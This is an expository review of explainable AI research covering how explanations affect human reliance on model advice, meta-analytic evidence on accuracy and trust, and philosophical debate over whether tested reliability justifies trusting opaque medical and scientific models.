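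Hasić and colleagues planted a small marker in 2% of a set of digit pictures and a hospital's mark in 6% of a set of chest X-rays. Predictions that relied on these shortcuts ranked as more unusual than ordinary ones 98.7% of the time for the digits and every time for the X-rays. The edits fell mostly on the planted marks, so the reviewer could see what to investigate. The method worked because the shortcuts were rare. If a model used a shortcut for most of its predictions, as the wolf classifier did with snow, those predictions would not be unusual and the program might flag nothing.

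## How explanations change what people decide

An engineer who suspects a fault can run extra tests, but a loan officer with a queue of applications usually has only one screen, which shows the applicant's details, the model's advice and perhaps a short list of weighted features. She uses the list to form a view of the model, for instance that it relies on sensible evidence, and then uses that view to decide whether to accept or override the advice. She may misread the model, or she may understand it well and still be unable to tell whether it is right about this applicant.

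### Reliance and team performance

People overrely on a model when they accept its wrong advice, and underrely on it when they reject its correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, describes appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A person and a model have complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone.

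Suppose a model advises on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. Three officers handle the same applications, and each would be right about 75 without help:

| Officer | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Sceptical | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| Discriminating | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 88 |

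The officer who accepts all the model's advice has an overreliance of 100% and only matches the model's performance. The sceptical officer halves her overreliance but also rejects ten correct pieces of advice, so she gains nothing. The discriminating officer relies on the model appropriately in 88 cases, with an overreliance of 40%. She achieves complementary performance because 88 is more than the 80 cases the model gets right alone and the 75 an officer gets right alone.

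For any yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *o* the rate of overreliance and *u* the rate of underreliance. Then

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

and the team beats the model only if *u* is below (1 − *o*)(1 − *a*)/*a*. With an overreliance of 40%, an officer can reject up to 15% of the correct advice from a model that is right 80% of the time and still come out ahead. If the model is right 95% of the time, she can reject only about 3%. A very accurate model therefore leaves little room for useful overrides.

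*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging reliance by outcomes. By that standard, if two loan applicants have identical files and only one repays, accepting the same advice is appropriate for one and overreliance for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. The paper proposes asking instead whether the loan officer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the model, given what she knew. Most experiments still use outcomes, which are easier to count.

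When there are many possible answers, low overreliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model that labels images is right 10% of the time, and two people can always recognise when it is. One is 80% accurate alone and 82% accurate with the model's help, while the other goes from 50% to 55%. Both rely on the model almost perfectly, so studies have to measure accuracy as well.

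### What explanations add to advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of people making classification decisions. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The effects below are differences in average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores:

| Advice with explanations compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
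|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Advice alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

About 4,589 participants were in the comparison of explained advice with no support, and 7,706 were in the comparison of explained advice with unexplained advice. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, explained advice raises accuracy by about 8 points over working unaided but by only 1.4 points over unexplained advice, so most of the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanation.

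Even the 1.4-point estimate may be too high. Studies with a higher risk of bias, for instance because they did not describe how they assigned people to groups, reported larger gains from explanations. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but without them the effect drops to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. In the comparison with no support, however, the low-risk studies found the larger effect.

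The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant. Haag stresses that results depend on the task. However, excluding five unusual results out of 68 removed most of the variation between studies, which suggests that a small effect is fairly typical rather than an average of large gains and large losses. The analysis covers only accuracy, so explanations might still save time or help people learn.

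Teams of people and AI also rarely beat their better member. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, with and without explanations, and found that combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). An update from the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), puts the loss at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), although combinations still beat people working alone by 0.53. The 2024 paper found gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. The formula above suggests one reason for the losses, since people working with a very accurate model can easily lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gain by catching errors.

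Explanations have a somewhat clearer relationship with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218), which they call moderate in some places and weak in others. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which record how people feel about a system, not whether it deserves their trust.

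### Explanations that make checking cheap

These effects may be small because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that overreliance is often such a choice rather than an unavoidable bias.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to a user, and the model is right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice without checking earns her 8 points on average. Checking every answer earns her 10 points minus the effort of checking, measured in the same points, so checking is worthwhile only if the effort is below 2 points. An explanation changes her choice only if it reduces the effort from above 2 points to below 2. It makes no difference on an easy task, where the effort is already below 2, or on a hard task where the explanation is itself hard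 to read and the effort stays above 2. If a right answer becomes worth 50 points, the limit rises to 10, and she will check more often with or without an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

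The first experiment, with 340 people, compared suggestions with and without highlighted paths. In the table, zero means that the path made no difference, and a positive number means that it reduced overreliance:

| Maze size | Estimated reduction, on the statistical model's scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

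The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction in the medium mazes. They then made the explanation harder to read by replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"). Overreliance was higher with the written directions than with the highlighted path, and no lower than with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, they made errors obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion.

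Overreliance also fell when the bonus for each right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last experiment, participants valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to read.

These results fit the account well, but the highlighted path is an unusually powerful explanation. It shows the proposed solution, and if it crosses a wall, that proves the solution wrong. A list of weighted features doesn't allow this kind of check. If the loan officer reads that a steady income added 0.45 to the prediction, she learns something about the model, but she can't use it to check whether the applicant will repay.

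Fok and Weld argue that this is the general problem. They listed 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and no team achieved complementary performance. In three more, teams did achieve it, but so did teams that saw only the advice and a confidence score. In the remaining five, the explanation let people check the answer, and teams achieved complementary performance in all five. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known.

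Highlighting part of the input can help readers check a model's answer on one task and not on another. If a model answers "Ulm" to a question about Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that names Ulm in a trusted encyclopedia, readers can confirm the answer without reading further. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, they still have to read the rest, because the reviewer may have hated the film overall.

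A feature list can still show that advice rests on a spurious feature, but Fok and Weld point out that such clear cases are rare. A model may be wrong for a plausible reason, and then the explanation looks fine. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this still has to work out the answer herself.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation may make the model look competent even when it doesn't help people check an answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier experiments with people and models of similar accuracy found that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was correct or not.

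This improves decisions only if the model is right more often than the officer when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 20 applications, and the model is right about 14 of them. If explanations lead her to accept the model's answer on 10 of the 20, regardless of whether it is right, she can expect to correct seven mistakes and make three new ones. If the model is right about only six of the 20, she can expect to correct three mistakes and make seven new ones. She has learned nothing about the applicants in either case. Fok and Weld therefore distrust experiments in which explanations made people more accurate but never more accurate than the model, since blindly accepting the model's answers would produce the same result.

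The maze experiments provide some evidence against this account. The written directions were too laborious to be much use, but they did not increase overreliance more than a suggestion alone did. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried to remove anything that might encourage trust, so a polished commercial product could have a stronger effect.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed data from an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that LIME heatmaps, which highlighted influential words, raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (7 to 13). Control heatmaps, which highlighted random words, raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The content of the LIME explanations may therefore account for only a small part of their benefit. Perhaps any heatmap makes a model look better informed, or makes people read the review again.

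### How much an explanation could have helped

Guo and colleagues' main question was how much any explanation could have improved these decisions. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth. Let *R*₀ be her average score if she has to decide without seeing the case, and *R*ₓ her average score if she sees all its features. The most that anyone could gain from using the case well is

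*R*ₓ − *R*₀

An ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computes it from the features and the prediction, and she already has both. Explanations can help real people only because people do not use all the information in front of them.

Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and an ideal reader of the text would be right 90% of the time. An explanation computed from the text can't raise anyone's accuracy above 90%. If people already reach 85% unaided, even a perfect explanation can add only 5 percentage points, and an experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence about the quality of the explanations.

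For the real hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues estimate a possible gain over guessing of about 50 points. People's unaided judgements accounted for only about a fifth of that, which left plenty of room for help. By contrast, when people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what was in people's own judgements, and the four kinds tested changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. They recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people miss.

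The ceiling, which is the ideal decision-maker's performance, is an estimate. Every text or X-ray is unique, so a program given enough detail could memorise the right answers and make the ideal decision-maker look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-out data, but a different grouping could give a different ceiling.

They also disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to let people check the answer. An explanation may instead help someone use information that the model lacks. Suppose the officer has learned from a phone call that the applicant is about to lose her job. If a list shows that the approval rests on a steady income, the officer knows to override it, although the list alone proves nothing about repayment. Fok and Weld could reply that the officer is still checking the advice, using the list and the phone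 call together, but even then the list helps because the officer has information that the model lacks.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

Most of these experiments did not vary how accurately the explanations described the model. In practice, that accuracy varies a good deal, and the officer usually can't tell how accurate her explanations are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this factor in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by using a simulated AI whose rule they knew exactly.

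The AI sorted wavy lines into two classes according to whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of each line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the relevant stretch. Four groups of about 50 people saw heatmaps that highlighted 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, depending on the group. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

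| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At an overlap of 70%, people did little better than chance, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The result at 85% is inconclusive, because the 6.6-point drop could be due to chance, but the true drop could also be almost 15 points. People may therefore still have no working understanding of a model even when the explanation method is right about most of what it highlights.

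Correct explanations were not enough either. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and many of the others were close to chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule. The study had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. It also tested only the first of the officer's two steps, forming a view of the model, and didn't test whether people then accept the right advice.

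People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups could hardly predict its answers. Ratings of understanding and explanation quality correlated with accuracy mainly when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

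### Perceived trust and warranted trust

Language models can now explain a technical chart in fluent prose, which may widen the gap between how informed readers feel and how informed they are. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026) reported an experiment in which 128 people looked at seven explanation charts, including LIME and SHAP plots, with and without a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After each chart, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction.

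With the texts, the average rating for understanding rose by 0.35 points (0.27 to 0.43), from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust rose by 0.26 points (0.18 to 0.33), from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Nearly all the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding, but Truss and colleagues did not vary understanding independently, so they can't show that one caused the other.

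The texts also did more than explain the charts. The instructions to the language model asked it to end with the benefits for real users and to include any known improvements in accuracy. The text about a heatmap of a faulty circuit board therefore told readers that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and faulty boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reasonable ground for trusting the system, but a reader could accept it without understanding the heatmap at all. (The heatmap itself is a good example of cheap checking, since an inspector can look at the highlighted component.)

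Trust is warranted when the system is likely to be right in the situation where someone relies on it. Atf and Lewis similarly distinguish trust, which is a person's belief, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Suppose the same kind of text raises trust from 3.76 to 4.01 both for a model that is right 95% of the time and for one that is right 60% of the time. The increase may be justified for the better model, but readers could not tell from the ratings which model that is. Truss and colleagues' participants did not decide whether to accept advice, and the experiment did not compare good predictions with bad ones, so it cannot show whether the texts made trust more accurate or just higher.

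To find that out, researchers have to vary how good the model is and see whether trust changes with it. An explanation of a bad model should lower trust, as LIME's did for most of the students who had trusted the husky classifier. Researchers also have to measure people's decisions, because people can prefer designs that help them less. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with designs that made people think before they used the AI's help, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. These designs reduced overreliance, but people also accepted correct advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

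## Whether tested reliability is enough to accept an opaque model

A hospital could test whether a model deserves its trust by running it on many cases and counting its errors, without examining how it works. Most patients accept blood tests on similar grounds. The philosophical defence of this approach is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

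### From espresso machines to algorithms

Computational reliabilism descends from process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On Goldman's view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we can't expect the same after a lucky cup from a bad machine. The drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works.

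Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than a person could check. They followed Goldman's definition almost exactly, holding that a belief about a simulation's result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. Goldman did not require believers to show that their process is reliable, but scientists do have to show this, so Durán and Formanek added that researchers need reasons to consider their checks reliable. Those reasons rest on other methods, which need reasons of their own, and they do not say where this chain ends.

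*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended the theory to machine learning. In this account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Its makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it using reliability indicators, which are methods, measurements and practices that give grounds for expecting true outputs.

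For Durán, reliability is a propensity: how the algorithm would perform over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A model that has been right 300 times may have been given only easy cases, so its record is only evidence of its reliability.

### Reliability indicators

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
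- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. One team, for example, compared two epidemic simulations, one that represented individual Italians and one that modelled whole populations and the travel between them.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that work tend to survive, and failures change how people write software. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly.
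- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the data, settings and assumptions. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source by itself, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Verification is less useful for a deep network than for a simulation. A network learns its function from data, so there are no equations to check its outputs against, and engineers can verify only the software that trains and runs it. Evidence that the network is reliable therefore has to come mostly from validation.

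Durán argues that an algorithm for scientific use needs more than good technical performance. It should also draw on established knowledge in its field, and its outputs should survive debate and testing by other researchers. He illustrates this with BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of known links between diseases, genes and drugs. In 2020 its users identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could expose some patients to further infections, and the debate helped establish when the recommendation was sound.

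Durán's example of accuracy without justification is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC does not measure that. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

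Durán objects that the network ignores everything known about crime from law, psychology and social science, so its accuracy cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal. Part of the problem might show up in ordinary testing. If the two sets of photographs came from different sources, as the COVID-19 X-rays did, the network could do well on held-out photographs and fail on new ones. But Durán's objection would hold even if the network did well on new photographs too, because the labels record convictions and police searches, which depend on laws and policing as well as on what people did.

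Durán acknowledges that indicators can be hard to measure and can conflict, and he gives no rule for weighing them. A hospital can therefore use his theory to decide what kinds of evidence to collect, but not to decide how much is enough.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In a well-known argument for judging a method by its results, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) discusses London's argument.

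London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they believed removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy.

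However, the comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than accuracy. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas many tests of medical models only compare outputs with stored records. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes an opaque model in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and predicted whether someone was in cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected significantly more cardiac arrests than human dispatchers did, and it was faster. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts, which they were free to ignore, did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them.

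The dispatchers seem to have ignored many of the alerts. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations may have contributed, along with poor training and frequent false alarms, but no study has tested these possibilities. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against London's charge of prejudice. The Copenhagen trial gives that defence some support, because a more accurate model doesn't help patients if staff ignore it. The trial also supports London's demand for careful testing, since only a trial could have revealed the problem.

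### What a clean test record supports

Imagine that a hospital tests a model on 300 cases, drawn at random from the patients it will serve, and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

For an error rate of 1%, this chance is 4.9%. For 2%, it is 0.2%. The usual convention is to set the upper limit where the chance falls to 5%, which happens at an error rate of 0.99%. The hospital can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 1%. For a clean record of *n* cases, the limit is roughly 3/*n*:

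| Cases tested | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are ten scans from each of 30 patients, and the model is always right or always wrong about all the scans of one patient, the record provides only as much evidence as 30 independent cases, and the limit is 9.5%.

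It also assumes that the hospital chose the model before looking at the results. If 20 models each have a true error rate of 1%, and each is tested on a separate set of 300 cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make no errors. A hospital that picks the model with the best result should test it again on new patients.

Above all, the limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Testing a model on a sample of one hospital's patients from last year does not by itself show how reliable it will be at another hospital, or at the same hospital next year. Most objections to relying on tested reliability concern this possible difference between the test cases and the cases the model is later used on.

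### Which cases the record covers

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that people can measure reliability over a whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease. A model may be more reliable than doctors at one of these levels and less reliable at another, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level. If only 30 of the 300 patients in the hospital's test were over 80, the relevant limit for an 85-year-old may be 9.5% instead of 1%.

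The proportion of the face classifier's positive answers that are right depends on how common the criminal group is in the population tested, even if its accuracy within each group stays the same. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of people in each group. About 40% of the photographs showed people from the criminal group, so about 93% of its positive answers would be right. If it were applied to 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 belonged to that group, it would flag 95 of the 100 but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its positive answers would be right.

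Conditions of use can also differ from test conditions. Theunissen and Browning describe a system from Google that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on well-lit, perfectly centred images. In clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system did much worse on these or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

Defenders of reliabilism can accept these examples because they treat reliability as relative to stated conditions. Durán says that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgements. Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, although reporters also found that IBM had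 exaggerated Watson's abilities. The practical reply is to test a model on the patients and equipment it will be used with.

This reply works well for large groups but less well for individuals. No hospital has tested a model on 300 women aged 85 with asthma, diabetes and a pacemaker. To apply a model's test record to such a patient, a doctor has to judge which of these facts could affect the model's answer. She can't judge this from error counts alone and needs some knowledge of the disease, the training data or the model.

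Theunissen and Browning propose that an "institutional explanation" can supply part of this knowledge. It is an account of how people designed and tested a system, which patients the data came from and who will correct its faults. A doctor who knows that a skin cancer detector learned mainly from light-skinned patients knows to be careful when using it on darker-skinned patients, even if she can't get an explanation of any single prediction.

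### When the world or the model changes

A model can also become less reliable after it passes its test because of dataset shift. Hatherley gives three examples. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, wealthier people may move into the area, or a celebrity's illness may prompt many more people to seek a diagnosis.

Doboszewski and Elder describe a network, trained on simulated universes, that could estimate the density of matter in a universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. But it could not do this for galaxies from a different simulation program.

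To guard against such failures, Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for relying on an opaque method in astronomy. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should track biases that their choices introduce. They should test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. In a new domain, they should trust its results only where independent methods agree.

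The conditions rule out some attractive results. PRIMO, an image-making algorithm, can use patterns learned from simulations to sharpen a picture of a black hole beyond the resolution of the telescopes. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider this extra detail reliable, because no independent observation can check it.

A hospital can check for dataset shift by continuing to test the model, but small samples can miss a real decline. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3% and the staff check 100 cases a month, then in about one month out of five they will see one error or none. Some outcomes also take years to learn, such as whether a borrower repays a bank loan.

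Updating the model is the usual remedy for shift, but the old test record applies only to the old version. Suppose the old version is right about 90 of 100 test patients and the new one about 93. The new version may have corrected nine of the old errors but misdiagnosed six patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly. Doctors who had learned when to rely on the old version would not expect those six errors. Hatherley cites evidence that, for this reason, teams of people and models do worse for a while after updates.

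Developers can measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 84 out of 90, or 93%. A high score means fewer surprises for doctors, but it does not show which patients the changes affect. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when experts cannot explain why two versions give different outputs for the same input. Ordinary post hoc explanations describe only one version at a time. Explanations that compare versions could help, but Hatherley expects them to be approximate too, and to give busy users more to read.

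Human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, but Hatherley argues that a colleague can answer questions about the change, whereas a small update to a model can alter its behaviour in unexpected ways and affect far more decisions. Speed may be the more practical difference, because a hospital can't easily collect 300 new confirmed diagnoses to retest a model that changes every week.

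### When a reliable model contradicts an expert

If a model recommends one treatment and a doctor prefers another, computational reliabilism suggests following the more reliable of the two. Hatherley objects that people seldom know which one that is. Claims that models outperform doctors have often turned out to be exaggerated, and the result can depend on which patients the comparison includes.

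Even a model known to be more accurate than a doctor can often be wrong when the two disagree. Suppose the model is right on 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and the doctor on 80%, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the model is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. Following the model is still the better policy if the doctor knows nothing else, but it is much less reliable in these cases than its overall accuracy suggests.

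The doctor often has information that is not in the records, perhaps from examining the patient or from something she heard. She then needs to know how often the model is right when it disagrees with a doctor who has such information, and its overall accuracy doesn't show this. A hospital could measure it by recording disagreements and their outcomes. Until it does, the doctor has no firm basis for deferring to the model in those cases or for always overruling it.

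### Rare errors with serious consequences

An error rate gives every error the same weight, so a more accurate model may still do more harm. Suppose that per 1,000 patients, a model makes 20 errors, five of them missed cancers, and doctors make 40, one of them a missed cancer. If a missed cancer counts as 100 units of harm and any other error as one, the model's errors add up to 515 units and the doctors' to 139.

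A reliabilist can reply that the hospital should measure harm instead of counting errors. That is right in principle, but dangerous errors may be too rare to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes at most one dangerous error in 10,000 cases, a hospital needs to test about 30,000 cases and find no dangerous errors. If it tests only 300 and finds none, it can show only that the rate is at most about 100 in 10,000.

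The other remedy is to limit what an error can do. The Therac-25 machine had no independent safety mechanism to stop an overdose when its software failed. If a model makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000 and a separate check misses one such error in 100, a dangerous error gets through in one case in 100,000. This holds only if the two fail independently, and a doctor who approves whatever the model recommends is not an independent check. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

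### Average scores and dependable performance

Current language models can have a high average score and still be far from dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had sometimes answered wrongly.

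The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. This partly helps testers, who can look for the weak areas and warn users about them. In the study, visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. But clustering also makes asking again a poor way for users to check an answer, because the model may well repeat its mistake.

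People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask the same people to answer repeatedly, so the study has no measure of people's consistency to compare with the models'.

An average can also hide the effect of a condition that nobody thought to vary. For example, a coding model might complete 80% of a set of tasks when the instructions describe them as work on a game, but only 50% when the instructions describe the same tasks as work for a bank.

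A tester who used only the first description would overestimate the model's performance under the second by 30 percentage points. The tasks need the same skills, so few testers would think to vary how they describe the work. A reliabilist can account for this gap by adding the task's wording to the conditions of use, but only after someone discovers that the wording matters.

### What explanations could add

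An explanation might help people discover such conditions before the model fails. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for using post hoc explanations in science. Critics such as Rudin object that these explanations only approximate the model. Oh replies that scientists often use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease, and that science has always made progress with simplified accounts. An explanation can be useful without being exactly true if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests.

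Oh's main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue. Most accounts of the disease concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin. The attributions for the best network instead highlighted two other types of cell and nerve tissue, as well as fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

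The measurements, not the heatmaps, justify believing this result, but the researchers might never have thought to measure the distance without the heatmaps. Oh therefore defends explanations convincingly as a source of hypotheses, but less convincingly as evidence. The paper acknowledges that it relies on one case study and doesn't say how to measure whether an explanation is close enough to the truth.

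*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, makes the broader claim that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiments Haag pooled give little support to the claim about accuracy, because explanations added almost no accuracy beyond advice alone. But a doctor's duty to give patients reasons does not depend on whether those reasons make her more accurate.

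Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set stricter terms. They doubt that anyone can say when a test record is large and varied enough to justify trust without some understanding of the model. But they also hold that an explanation deserves no trust unless it is robust in two ways:

- **Across inputs.** One method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones.
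- **Across methods.** Several methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, and should not agree when the cases are clearly different.

For a single method, let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be two cases, each consisting of an input and the model's output, and let *E*(*z*) be the explanation of a case. The requirement is then

if *d′*(*z*₁, *z*₂) < *ε*, then *d*(*E*(*z*₁), *E*(*z*₂)) < *δ*

if *d′*(*z*₁, *z*₂) > *ε′*, then *d*(*E*(*z*₁), *E*(*z*₂)) > *δ′*

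Here *d′* measures how different the cases are, *d* measures how different the explanations are, and the user sets the four tolerances. Schuster and Boge also allow a looser version, in which very different cases may occasionally have similar explanations. They apply the same idea to whole models.

Popular methods often fail. Adding the same constant to every input can change some saliency maps even though the network's predictions stay the same, which violates the first line. LIME's default version for tables can violate the second, because it gives the same explanation for inputs whose features fall in the same ranges, even if the model's outputs for them are far apart. Guided Backprop fails the version for whole models, because its maps for trained and random networks look almost alike.

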